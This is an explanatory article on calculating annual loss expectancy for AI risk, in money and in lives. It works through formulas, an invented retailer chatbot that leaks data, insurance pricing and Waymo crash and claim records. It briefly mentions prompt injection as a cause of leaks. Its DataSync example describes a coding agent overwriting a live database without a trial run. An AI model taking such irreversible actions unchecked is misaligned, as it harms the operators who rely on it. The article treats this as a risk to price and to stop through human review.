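# Annual loss expectancy for AI risk: calculating expected yearly losses in money and lives

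## How annual loss expectancy is defined and calculated

Annual loss expectancy (ALE) is the average loss per year that an analyst expects from a threat. The analyst estimates how many times a year the threat will occur and how much loss each occurrence will cause, and multiplies the two. US government computer specialists used the measure in the 1970s to decide what to spend on fire detectors, guards and backup power for computer rooms, and security courses still teach it. Researchers now apply the same calculation to artificial intelligence, often under another name. Some measure the loss in money, such as the damages a company would owe for its chatbot's output, and others measure it in deaths.

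### The formulas

The calculation often starts from something an organization owns. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a university textbook, defines the inputs. The asset value is what the thing is worth, and the exposure factor is the share of that value that one incident would destroy, from zero to one. Multiplying them gives the single loss expectancy (SLE), the average loss from one occurrence of the threat. The annual rate of occurrence (ARO) is the average number of times a year the analyst expects the threat to occur, and it can be below or above one.

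SLE = asset value × exposure factor

ALE = ARO × SLE

Suppose a company values its customer database at $400,000 and expects a break-in to destroy a quarter of that value. The single loss expectancy (SLE) is $100,000. If the company expects a break-in once every five years, the annual rate of occurrence (ARO) is 0.2 and the annual loss expectancy (ALE) is $20,000. In most years the company will lose nothing, and in a few it will lose $100,000 or more. The $20,000 is the average over many years.

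An ALE is mainly useful for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) told federal agencies to choose protective measures that cost less per year than the expected loss they prevent. A monitoring service that halved the rate of break-ins would save the company an expected $10,000 a year, so by this rule it is worth buying at $6,000 a year but not at $15,000.

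Asset value and exposure factor work better for a burned building than for most AI harms. Because the exposure factor cannot exceed one, the SLE cannot exceed the value of the asset, yet a chatbot that cost $50,000 to build could expose its owner to a million-dollar lawsuit. In such cases analysts skip the first formula and estimate the SLE directly. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025), a framework for calculating a company's return on AI, estimates the SLE from direct costs, remediation, regulatory penalties and damage to reputation.

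### A rate, not a probability

The ARO is a rate rather than a probability, so it can exceed one. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards, programmers expect to change a payment program 25 times in a year and an embezzler tampers with one change in ten, so the expected number of frauds that year is 2.5.

If events occur independently at a constant average rate λ (lambda), the number of events in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of no event is e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). For the database, with λ = 0.2, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is 18.1%, slightly below 20% because a few years will have two or more. At a rate of one a year the chance is 63%, and at 2.5 a year it is 92%.

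Using an event's annual probability instead of its annual rate makes the ALE too small. The error is trivial for rare events and grows for frequent ones. A power failure example in the 1974 guidelines uses annual "probabilities" of 0.75, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.09 for delays of one hour, four hours, eight hours and a day. Multiplying these by losses of $3,000, $21,000, $67,000 and $260,000 gives an ALE of $38,860. If the four figures are the chances of at least one such delay in a year, and delays are independent, then the corresponding rates are higher (1.39 a year for the one-hour delays) and the ALE is about $43,500.

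Incidents can also depend on each other. For example, one flaw in a widely used AI model could let attackers into several of a company's systems in the same week. When incidents cluster like this, the probability of a year with no incident is higher than e^(−λ), even though the average number per year (λ), and therefore the ALE, stays the same.

### Why the product is an average

Let N be the number of events in a year and X the loss from one event. In a year with exactly n events, the expected total is n × E(X), where E stands for the expected value, or average. Averaging over all the possible values of n gives:

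E(total loss) = E(N) × E(X)

This is ARO × SLE. *Chapter 7 Aggregate Loss Models*, from an open actuarial textbook, derives the result by assuming that the losses are independent of each other, that they all come from one distribution, and that their size is independent of their number. The formula still gives the correct average if the losses are correlated with each other, as long as their average size does not depend on the number of events.

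Averaging the number of attacks and the cost per attack separately can understate annual loss expectancy (ALE). Suppose half of all years are quiet, with one attack costing $10,000, and half are bad, with nine attacks costing $90,000 each. The average number of attacks is five. An analyst who takes the midpoint of the two costs per attack gets a single loss expectancy (SLE) of $50,000 and an ALE of $250,000. The true average is $410,000 a year, because attacks are both more frequent and more expensive in bad years. A more capable AI model could plausibly raise both the number of attacks and the damage from each, which would cause the same error. Calculating the yearly loss in each scenario before averaging avoids it.

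An analyst can add up the expected losses from different threats, whether or not the threats are related, as long as they count no loss twice. Srivastava (2026) makes this point in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI systems. The total covers only the threats the analyst has listed. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, suggested adding an "other" category for everything else and assigning it its own probability.

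### From single numbers to distributions

The 1974 guidelines already included both the name and the calculation. Reed's interim guide, *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*, followed in 1977. In 1979 the National Bureau of Standards published its *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*, better known as FIPS PUB 65. It adapted a procedure by Robert Courtney of IBM and expands ALE as both "annual loss exposure" and "annual loss expectancy". Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* mistakenly credits FIPS PUB 65 with proposing the measure, which had already appeared in the 1974 guidelines.

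The early guides used rough estimates. FIPS PUB 65 rounds every loss to a power of ten, from $10 to $100 million, and every frequency to one of eight steps between once in 300 years and 100 times a day. A $100,000 loss once in three years comes out at $30,000 a year. The justification is that estimates within a factor of ten are usually good enough, which seems fair for ranking threats but less so when the amount itself matters. In the 1974 guidelines, the estimated fraud loss from three payment programs falls from $155,000 a year to $20,000 after the analyst reconsiders the assumptions.

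A single number doesn't show that kind of uncertainty, and later methods use a distribution instead. One of the most popular is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which splits risk into the frequency and magnitude of loss, then splits each further. FAIR combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each uncertain input at random, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times to obtain a distribution of results. Wang, Neil and Fenton objected in 2019 that FAIR's algorithms restrict which distributions analysts can use and how far they can extend the model. According to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020), analysts can report the whole distribution or a single figure such as the average, so ALE is still one possible summary of a FAIR analysis.

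Simulation needs many draws, especially when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the average. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an introduction for actuaries, simulates ten years of ten losses each, drawn from a distribution in which the largest 5% of losses account for about 30% of the average. The true expected total is 5,000 a year, but the simulated years average about 3,835, which is 23% too low. An organization that relies on ten years of its own records faces the same problem.

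### Two threats with the same ALE

A threat that costs $100,000 once a year on average has an ALE of $100,000. So does one that costs $100 million once every thousand years on average, but few organizations would treat the two alike. A manager can budget for the yearly loss. The thousand-year loss will probably never happen in that manager's career, but it would bankrupt most companies if it did. Even if its estimated rate is exactly right, fifty years of records have a 95% chance of containing no such loss.

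A loss exceedance curve keeps the two threats apart. It is a graph of the probability that a year's losses exceed each possible amount. If events of both kinds occur independently at constant rates, some points on the two curves are:

| Loss in one year | $100,000 once a year | $100 million once in 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than $0 | 63% | 0.1% |
| More than $250,000 | 8% | 0.1% |
| More than $1 million | about 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |
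| More than $50 million | practically zero | 0.1% |

The area under the curve equals the ALE. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* states this result for total yearly losses in general. For the thousand-year loss, the curve is almost a rectangle, 0.1% high and $100 million wide, with an area of $100,000. The curve for the yearly loss encloses the same area, but it starts far higher and falls to almost nothing before it reaches $1 million. For Poisson events, the variance of the yearly total is λ × E(X²), so the standard deviation is $100,000 for the yearly loss but about $3.2 million for the thousand-year loss.

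Kaplan and Garrick called it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that definition equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They proposed defining risk as the whole curve instead. They added that a full account needs a family of curves, since the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies. For example, the thousand-year loss may really be a hundred-year loss, with an ALE of $1 million.

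Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes expected value as a "simple but insufficient" definition of risk. It is useful to someone who cares about average losses, but it cannot support the decisions of someone who is risk-averse and gives extra weight to the extremes. How much this matters depends on who bears the loss. A national government that carries thousands of unrelated risks will pay out something close to the sum of their ALEs each year, so the average is a good guide to its yearly losses. This is no longer true when the risks are related and many of the losses can fall in the same year.

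### Counting money and counting lives

The formula works in any unit that can be added. Suppose a fault in the AI system that controls a chemical plant has an ARO of 0.02, and the resulting accident would on average cost $30 million and kill four people. Multiplying the ARO by the financial SLE gives a financial ALE of $600,000 a year. Multiplying the same ARO by the human SLE gives a human ALE, which counts people harmed, of 0.08 deaths a year, or one death every 12.5 years on average.

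Srivastava says the severity in such sums must be a measured quantity, like currency, hours of outage or the number of people affected. A rating from "minor" to "severe" can't be used because the steps between grades have no fixed size, so an average of them is meaningless.

Analysts calculated expected deaths from other hazards long before AI risk became a concern. A report from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, compares natural and man-made hazards by fatalities alone. It uses expected values and, for most of the hazards, also curves of frequency against consequence. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* plots exceedance curves for deaths from tropical cyclones in the United States between 1851 and 2010. The Galveston hurricane of 1900 killed at least 8,000 people, so an average over these 160 years depends heavily on whether it includes that storm.

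FIPS PUB 65 instead expressed all harm in dollars, including harm to people, on the grounds that courts already use money to compensate both physical damage and mental anguish. By contrast, Kaplan and Garrick treated loss of life and loss of property as separate dimensions of damage, and Srivastava's method does not convert non-monetary harms into dollars to add them to financial ones. Combining lives and money into a single total requires an exchange rate, usually the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the money people would together pay for small risk reductions that prevent one expected death among them, though economists dispute how to derive it.

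### Measuring what AI adds

Criminals extorted companies before they had AI, so not all of the ALE of extortion is due to AI. The baseline is the expected yearly loss if attackers or operators had no AI, or only negligible AI. The additional ALE is the expected yearly loss with the AI system minus the baseline. For example, if attackers would cause two incidents a year at $50,000 each without AI, and three at $60,000 each with it, the baseline is $100,000 and the additional ALE is $80,000.

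The additional ALE is negative when an AI system prevents more loss than it causes, as a good fraud detector might. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* instead subtracts the ALE with AI from the current ALE, so a positive result is a saving. In both versions, one of the two ALEs is hypothetical, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without AI.

When records are missing, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates and ranges from specialists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines it with the other tools. The analyst first estimates the baseline, including how often attacks occur, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack causes. Experts then estimate how those inputs would change given evidence about an AI model, such as its benchmark score. Monte Carlo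 simulation uses the ranges in the experts' estimates to produce a distribution of the overall risk.

Other work on AI uses the same calculation under different names. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm and assumes this average is finite, which may not be true for the most extreme losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI systems, multiplies severity by probability by usage, because a system that handles more requests has more chances to fail.

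*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calculates an "expected annual liability" for a medium-sized chatbot platform. It multiplies about three million queries a year (10^6.5) by three probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which gives the equivalent of an ARO of about 0.3. Multiplying that by a loss of about $32,000 per case (10^4.5) gives $10,000 a year. But the loss per case could be anywhere from about $300 to about $3 million, so with the other inputs unchanged, the yearly figure could be anywhere from $100 to $1 million.

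The same paper responds to an objection from the researcher Dobbe, who argues that probabilistic risk assessment may be the wrong method for AI because failures emerge more from the interaction of software, people and institutions than from random faults in components. The paper replies that this is true of every complex engineered system. This fairly answers the charge that AI is a special case, but it does not make the three probabilities easier to estimate.

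## A company's expected yearly loss from its own AI system

In this invented example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent, an AI system that looks up accounts and answers questions. The agent sometimes reveals other customers' personal data, either by mistake or because an attacker has tricked it. It handles 2 million requests a year and fails in this way once per million requests, or twice a year. In three cases out of four, a filter or an employee stops the data before anyone outside sees it. The rest cause harm, so the ARO of harmful leaks is 0.5. Each harmful leak costs the retailer $400,000 and exposes 300 people on average.

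The retailer can buy a control for $60,000 a year that checks each reply against the account of the customer who is asking. With the control, only one in twenty failures causes harm.

| | Without the control | With the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures a year | 2 | 2 |
| Share that cause harm | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20 |
| ARO of harmful leaks | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Financial ALE | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Human ALE (people exposed) | 150 | 30 |
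| Chance of at least one harmful leak in a year | 39% | 10% |

The control reduces the expected loss by $160,000 a year, for a net benefit of $100,000, and 120 fewer people a year have their data exposed. The agent still makes as many errors as before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends safeguards of this kind, arguing that narrowing what a system may do and adding points where people can observe it can substantially reduce expected harm even if the failure rate stays the same.

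This calculation assumes that the leaks the control misses are no worse than the ones it stops. But a filter may catch common small leaks and miss unusual large ones. If the missed leaks cost $1 million on average, the ALE with the control is $100,000 and the net benefit falls to $40,000. If they average more than $1.4 million, the control costs more than it saves.

### From failure to harm to severity

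The example follows the structure of Srivastava's R-BED method. For a single request:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

The retailer's expected loss per request is one in a million × one in four × $400,000, or ten cents. Multiplying this by 2 million requests gives the ALE of $200,000.

Each of the three factors needs its own evidence, and the failure rate is the hardest to establish. Srivastava calculates that it takes 2,995 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At 2 million requests a year, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 2,000 failures and an ALE of $200 million. By the same formula, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take the retailer about 3 million tests without a failure, which equals a year and a half of the agent's normal traffic.

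The control is much easier to test because engineers can cause the failure on purpose and see what gets through. If they force 59 failures and no data escapes, they can be 95% confident that the control lets data escape in fewer than one in twenty failures. Both results assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

A company can also misestimate its ALE by multiplying the miss rates of safeguards that don't fail independently. Suppose one filter misses 10% of failures and a second misses 20%. Multiplying these rates implies that 2% of failures get past both filters, for an ALE of $16,000. But if everything the first filter misses also gets past the second, 10% of failures cause harm and the ALE is $80,000. Srivastava recommends using the whole range of possible combined miss rates, from zero to 10%, unless the company has evidence that the filters fail independently.

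R-BED also covers harm without any failure. The agent might correctly apply an unfair refund policy, or someone might use the agent for something it was not built to do, such as writing scam messages. For misuse, the analyst multiplies the probability of an attempt by its chance of success and by the severity of the harm. The attempt rate can change quickly, since people try more often once they hear that something works. Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented refund agent and says that nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

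### Before and after adopting the agent

The retailer also needs a baseline, since human staff leak data too. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* totals the change in ALE from adopting AI:

risk delta = sum of (current ALE − ALE with AI) over all identified scenarios

It then adds any reduction in risk to the project's benefits, and subtracts any increase in risk along with the full cost of owning the system. Suppose leaks by the retailer's staff had an ALE of $120,000, and the agent saves $900,000 a year in wages and costs $600,000 to run. Without the control, the agent raises the ALE from leaks to $200,000, a risk delta of −$80,000, and the project is worth $220,000 a year. With the control, the agent lowers the ALE to $40,000, a risk delta of +$80,000. The running cost rises to $660,000, and the project is worth $320,000 a year. The difference is the same $100,000 as before, but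 this comparison also shows whether the agent increases or reduces the retailer's expected loss from leaks.

Of these figures, a company is most likely to lack the $120,000, because it can get that number only by measuring the old process before replacing it. According to the framework, companies without such measurements credit AI with improvements that had other causes.

Some of its other advice could distort the result. It suggests holding 10% to 15% of the AI operating budget in reserve for unforeseen problems and treating the reserve as a committed cost. Money in a reserve belongs to the company until something goes wrong, so subtracting the whole reserve every year would overstate the cost. Under the framework, companies with high-risk systems also include possible fines under the EU's AI Act, weighted by the probability of a violation. The framework lists only the maximum fines, which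 for high-risk systems reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. Most fines would presumably be smaller, so a company that used the maximum as its SLE would overstate the ALE.

### Counting the same leak three times

The risk delta adds up every scenario on the company's list, so the total depends on how the company draws up the list. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts AI threats into nine domains and 53 narrower threats. The taxonomy links each domain to the kinds of loss it can cause: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. A privacy threat, for example, leads mainly to confidentiality and legal losses.

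Huwyler recommends choosing a probability distribution for each threat according to how the loss occurs and how large it can get. Each prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads, is an event that an analyst can count. Drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as the world changes, has no events to count, so the analyst has to estimate the yearly loss directly instead of using an ARO.

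Huwyler was able to classify all 133 incidents in a sample from the public AI Incident Database using the taxonomy. Misuse accounted for 61% of them and unreliable outputs for 27%. A company cannot calculate an annualized rate of occurrence (ARO) from these percentages, because the database does not record how many systems were running without incident.

A list this detailed makes double counting easy. In one leak at the retailer, an attacker might use a prompt injection, the agent might reveal personal data, and the attacker might copy the data out. The taxonomy has an entry for each step: "prompt injection" under misuse, "personal data leakage" under privacy and "data exfiltration" under threats to intellectual property. Suppose 60% of the harmful leaks begin with a prompt injection and 80% end with exfiltration. An analyst who costs each entry separately gets:

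| Entry on the list | ALE |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | $120,000 |
| Personal data leakage | $200,000 |
| Data exfiltration | $160,000 |
| Sum | $480,000 |
| Actual ALE of the leaks | $200,000 |

The control prevents four-fifths of harmful leaks, so it would now appear to save $384,000 a year. The real saving is $160,000 a year, and a retailer that relied on the higher figure and paid $300,000 a year for the control would lose $140,000 a year.

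Listing whole events, from cause to loss, avoids this. The probabilities of the steps within an event are multiplied, and only the losses from separate events are added. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* gives no rule for overlapping scenarios. Srivastava says that when listed pathways may overlap, the true expected loss lies between the largest single figure and the sum of all the figures, here between $200,000 and $480,000. Srivastava calls the sum the safe choice when the overlap is unknown. That is reasonable for setting aside money, but a high estimate of the loss also exaggerates what a control would save.

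### Simulating the loss

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier tool, ThreatFinderAI, which estimates a distribution of losses from a drawing of an AI system. The user draws the system from standard components, and the software looks up known threats to each one. For each threat that the user keeps, experts give low and high estimates of the loss per event and the number of events, with a level of confidence. The software fits a lognormal distribution, in which most losses are moderate and a few are very large, to the loss per event and a Poisson distribution to the number of events, then runs 100,000 simulations.

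The researchers tried it with a Swiss legal advisory company that was considering using a language model to draft objection letters. The largest risk was losing customers after a data leak. The estimates, with 90% confidence, were zero to five such events in ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each. The tool reported an "expected" loss of about 1.8 million francs, and the paper describes the results as annualized.

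That cannot be a yearly figure. If losses follow a lognormal distribution and 90% of them fall between 100,000 and 500,000 francs, the average loss is about 252,000 francs. Even five events in ten years would then cost about 126,000 francs a year. The reported figure looks more like a ten-year total, although it is high even for that.

The tool also calls the median (the value that half the simulated results exceed) "expected", whereas an ALE is a mean. The two can differ widely for rare events. The retailer has no harmful leak in 61% of years, so its median yearly loss is zero, while its ALE is $200,000.

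### Pricing one task at a time

The retailer's ALE averages over very different requests. Exporting a customer list can do much more damage than looking up a delivery date. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task separately, using the trace, the log of what the agent did. Xu, Dai and colleagues call this trace-economic underwriting and intend it for insuring agents.

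The method scores each action in the trace by multiplying its irreversibility by a weighted sum of four other ratings: how much the action affects, how uncertain it is, when it occurs and how clearly the log could tie a loss to it. An action that only reads a file has zero irreversibility, so its score is zero.

In their worked case, DataSync, a coding agent fixes a date error and then runs a migration on a live database. Most of its ten actions are harmless reads. The migration scores 0.621, by far the highest, because it overwrites live records without a trial run. The method combines the average score with the worst one to get 0.290 for the whole task, and a formula converts this into a 22.1% probability of failure. With $29,200 at stake:

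expected loss = 0.221 × $29,200 = $6,453

This calculation applies ALE to one task. A company that ran ten such migrations a year would have an ALE of about $64,500 from them. The premium for one migration is $12,324, which is higher than its expected loss of about $6,450. The premium is the sum of the expected loss plus 5%, a $50 charge, and 30% of $18,327, Xu and colleagues' figure for the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. The last part pays for the capital an insurer must hold against bad outcomes.

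The 22.1% figure is only as reliable as the formula that produced it, which uses default settings. Those settings give a failure probability of 4.7% even for a session in which the agent has only read files.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price for the whole product was off from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 a task, and the trace-based price was off by $569. But they generated the simulated traces from the true failure probabilities, so the traces were bound to be informative. Real traces were less informative. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the risk score rated a failed task riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

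The method looks more useful for deciding when a person should step in. In DataSync, a rule that stopped the agent when the failure probability passed 15% would have halted it before the migration. Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation on 1,000 real coding logs, intervening only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of a review. Reviewing 19% of tasks this way cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The dollar amounts were still assumptions, which they scaled to public incidents because insurers have few settled claims for AI agents. They limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, which includes the retailer's agent but excludes general-purpose assistants.

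### Losses that fall on other people

The main objection to a company's ALE is that it leaves out harm to everyone else. The retailer's $400,000 per leak includes only what the retailer pays. Suppose that is $250,000 for investigation and repair, a $100,000 fine and $50,000 in compensation, while the 300 customers each suffer $1,000 of harm.

| Loss from one harmful leak | To the retailer | To society |
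| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation and repair | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Fine | $100,000 | $0 |
| Compensation | $50,000 | $0 |
| Harm to customers, before compensation | $0 | $300,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $550,000 |

The fine and the compensation cost the retailer money, but they only transfer it to other parties. Society's ALE is $275,000, compared with the retailer's $200,000. The gap can change decisions. If the control cost $200,000 a year, the retailer would turn it down because it would reduce the retailer's expected yearly losses by only $160,000, even though it would reduce society's by $220,000. A company's figure can also overstate the loss to society. In the ThreatFinderAI case, the largest loss was of customers, many of whom would presumably have gone to another firm.

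*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) puts the total expected damage from a security breach at (1 + e) × probability × loss, where e is the harm to outsiders as a share of the company's own loss. In its model, a company that ignores harm to outsiders uses AI more widely than is best for society. If a regulator can limit deployment but not set security spending, setting e at 1 for financial services lowers the best level of deployment from 1.84 to 0.26 on the model's scale. The values of e, from 0.3 for retail to 1.5 for healthcare, are assumptions, so the results show the direction of the problem but are weak evidence of its size. The formula also counts the company's entire loss, including any fines, as a loss to society.

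One reply is that liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that greater liability leads companies to spend more on checking their AI agents' work. If the retailer had to compensate its customers in full, each leak would cost it $650,000 and it would pay up to $260,000 a year for the control. That is more than the $220,000 the control saves society, because the retailer would also be paying the fine.

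In practice, liability often doesn't cover the full loss. Few people would sue over $1,000, and some would never learn where the leak came from. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for losses from their systems' errors, and that a provider with no liability would spend too little on safety. Insurance doesn't solve this by itself because, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the reach of liability determines how far insurers can act as regulators.

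Liability can also make the ALE harder to estimate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that companies may hide the findings of an investigation into a failure to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Other companies then can't use those findings to estimate how often such failures happen.

Another reply is that a company's ALE is meant to measure the company's own losses, not harm to society. Huwyler distinguishes a company's own exposure from the harm a system could do to society, which is the basis on which the AI Act grades systems. This is a fair defense of the ALE as a budgeting tool, but it also means that a low financial ALE is no evidence that a system is safe for its users.

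The human ALE partly fills this gap because it counts 150 people exposed a year whether or not the retailer pays them anything, but it counts them all equally. For most people a leaked address is a nuisance, but for someone hiding from a violent former partner it could be a disaster. Averaging harm ratings from 1 to 5 would obscure the harm to that person, because 299 people at level 1 and one at level 5 average 1.01.

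R-BED estimates the probability that harm reaches a stated level, rather than averaging such ratings. If one harmful leak in fifty put someone in physical danger, the retailer would expect such a leak once in a hundred years and would report that figure next to the $200,000. Srivastava adds that no business benefit can justify accepting an outcome the company has ruled out. Some laws and safety frameworks likewise set separate thresholds for deaths and for money.

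## What insurance claims show about AI losses

The retailer had to estimate its leak rate from tests. An insurer that covers many similar customers can instead use their past claims, if there are enough. Driverless cars now have a usable record of claims, but most other uses of AI do not.

### From expected loss to premium

The pure premium is the amount an insurer expects to pay in claims on a policy in a year. It is the insurer's ALE for that policy, so it includes only the losses the policy covers. Suppose the retailer doesn't use the control and buys a policy that pays for investigation, repair and compensation but not for fines. The retailer pays the first $50,000 of each covered loss, which is called the deductible. An average leak costs the retailer $400,000, including $300,000 in covered costs. If the covered costs of every leak exceed the deductible, the insurer pays an average of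 $250,000 per leak. At 0.5 leaks a year, the pure premium is $125,000, while the retailer's ALE is $200,000.

The price of the policy is higher than the pure premium:

premium = pure premium + expenses + margin for uncertainty + cost of capital

Expenses include commissions and handling claims. The margin protects the insurer if its estimate of the average is too low. Capital is the money an insurer holds so it can still pay claims in a bad year, and its investors expect a return on it. If expenses are $30,000, the margin is $15,000 and the insurer pays 8% a year on $500,000 of capital, the premium is $210,000.

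The retailer would then pay more than its whole ALE to insure part of its losses. It might still buy the policy, because a year with three or four leaks could ruin the business. But a premium is a poor estimate of expected loss, and using this one would overstate the insurer's expected payments by 68%.

### Claims against driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarizes the results. Over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for bodily injury. The claim rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than for human-driven cars in the same areas.

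Because part of that gap could come from comparing new cars with old ones, the study also compared Waymo with latest-generation human-driven cars that have modern driver-assistance features. Waymo's rates were still 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for bodily injury, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

These rates become a yearly number of claims once the size of the fleet is known. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. If the claim rates stay the same, the expected numbers are:

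| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims in 25.3 million miles | 9 | 2 |
| Claims per million miles | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Expected claims a year for the fleet | 74 | 16 |
| 95% range | 34 to 140 | 2 to 59 |
| Human drivers over the same distance | about 620 | about 205 |

The ranges assume that claims are independent and follow a Poisson distribution. Because there were only two injury claims, the highest plausible number is about thirty times the lowest. Even so, the top of each range is far below the figure for human drivers.

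To calculate a pure premium, an insurer also needs the average cost of a claim. With invented averages of $6,000 for property damage and $60,000 for an injury, the fleet's expected claims come to about $1.4 million a year, or less than one cent a mile. At the same average costs, human drivers' claims would come to about $16 million a year. That is the baseline, so the additional ALE is about −$14.6 million.

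The weak point is the assumption that a claim against a robotaxi costs the same as a claim against an ordinary driver. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 report for CyberCube, a company that models cyber losses for insurers, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum list two much larger cases. Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, paid $8 million to $12 million after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A Florida jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver was using its driver-assistance system. If Waymo's fleet had one $10 million claim every five years, that alone would add an average of $2 million a year and more than double the pure premium. The record contains only two injury claims, which is too few to estimate how often such cases occur.

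### Crashes are not claims

Crash reports cover many more miles. US regulators require operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including minor ones, under a rule called the Standing General Order. Waymo uses these reports to compare 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with human driving in the five metropolitan areas where it operates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
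| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in the same counties, including people who are drunk or tired. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

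A less obvious mistake is to compare Waymo's crash rate with human crashes per mile instead of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, and the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so this mistake would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, analyzed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer crashes with injuries. Both findings can be right, because police-reportable crashes include many in which nobody was hurt.

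An insurer that used crash rates as claim rates would charge far too much. Jang counts 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 in about 116 million miles, or 5.59 per million miles. That is about 13 times the combined rate of 0.43 claims per million miles in the Swiss Re work, though the periods differ. Many of the crashes are trivial. In 41% of the reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, the impact changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile an hour.

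The type of crash also affects who pays. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that, at 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's newer data, injury crashes of this kind are 96% below the human rate, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below. The driver behind is usually liable for a rear-end crash. If robotaxis are mostly the vehicles in front, other drivers' insurers pay, which may help explain why injury claims fell further than injury crashes.

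### Why deaths are still too few to estimate

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate on US roads at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's data would barely rule out a true rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, the low end of the human range. With one death, the 95% range would run from about 0.01 to 2.1 per 100 million miles. Since the fleet drives 208 million miles a year, that would mean between one death in fifty years and four deaths a year.

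Serious injuries give a firmer result than deaths because there are more of them. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers. If deaths fell by the same 95% from a human rate of 1.25 per 100 million miles, the fleet's ALE in lives would be about 0.13 deaths a year instead of 2.6. But that is a guess about the most severe crashes based on less severe ones. The human rate is also a national average that includes rural roads and freeways, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

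The crash reports also record only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that seriously injures four people looks the same as one that seriously injures one person. Waymo can therefore publish the number of crashes prevented, but not the number of people spared injury, which a human ALE requires.

### A new city or a new version of the software

Waymo's record comes from pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) notes, and an insurer has to set a price for the next city before the cars have driven there. Actuaries handle thin records with a credibility weight, Z, between zero and one:

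estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate

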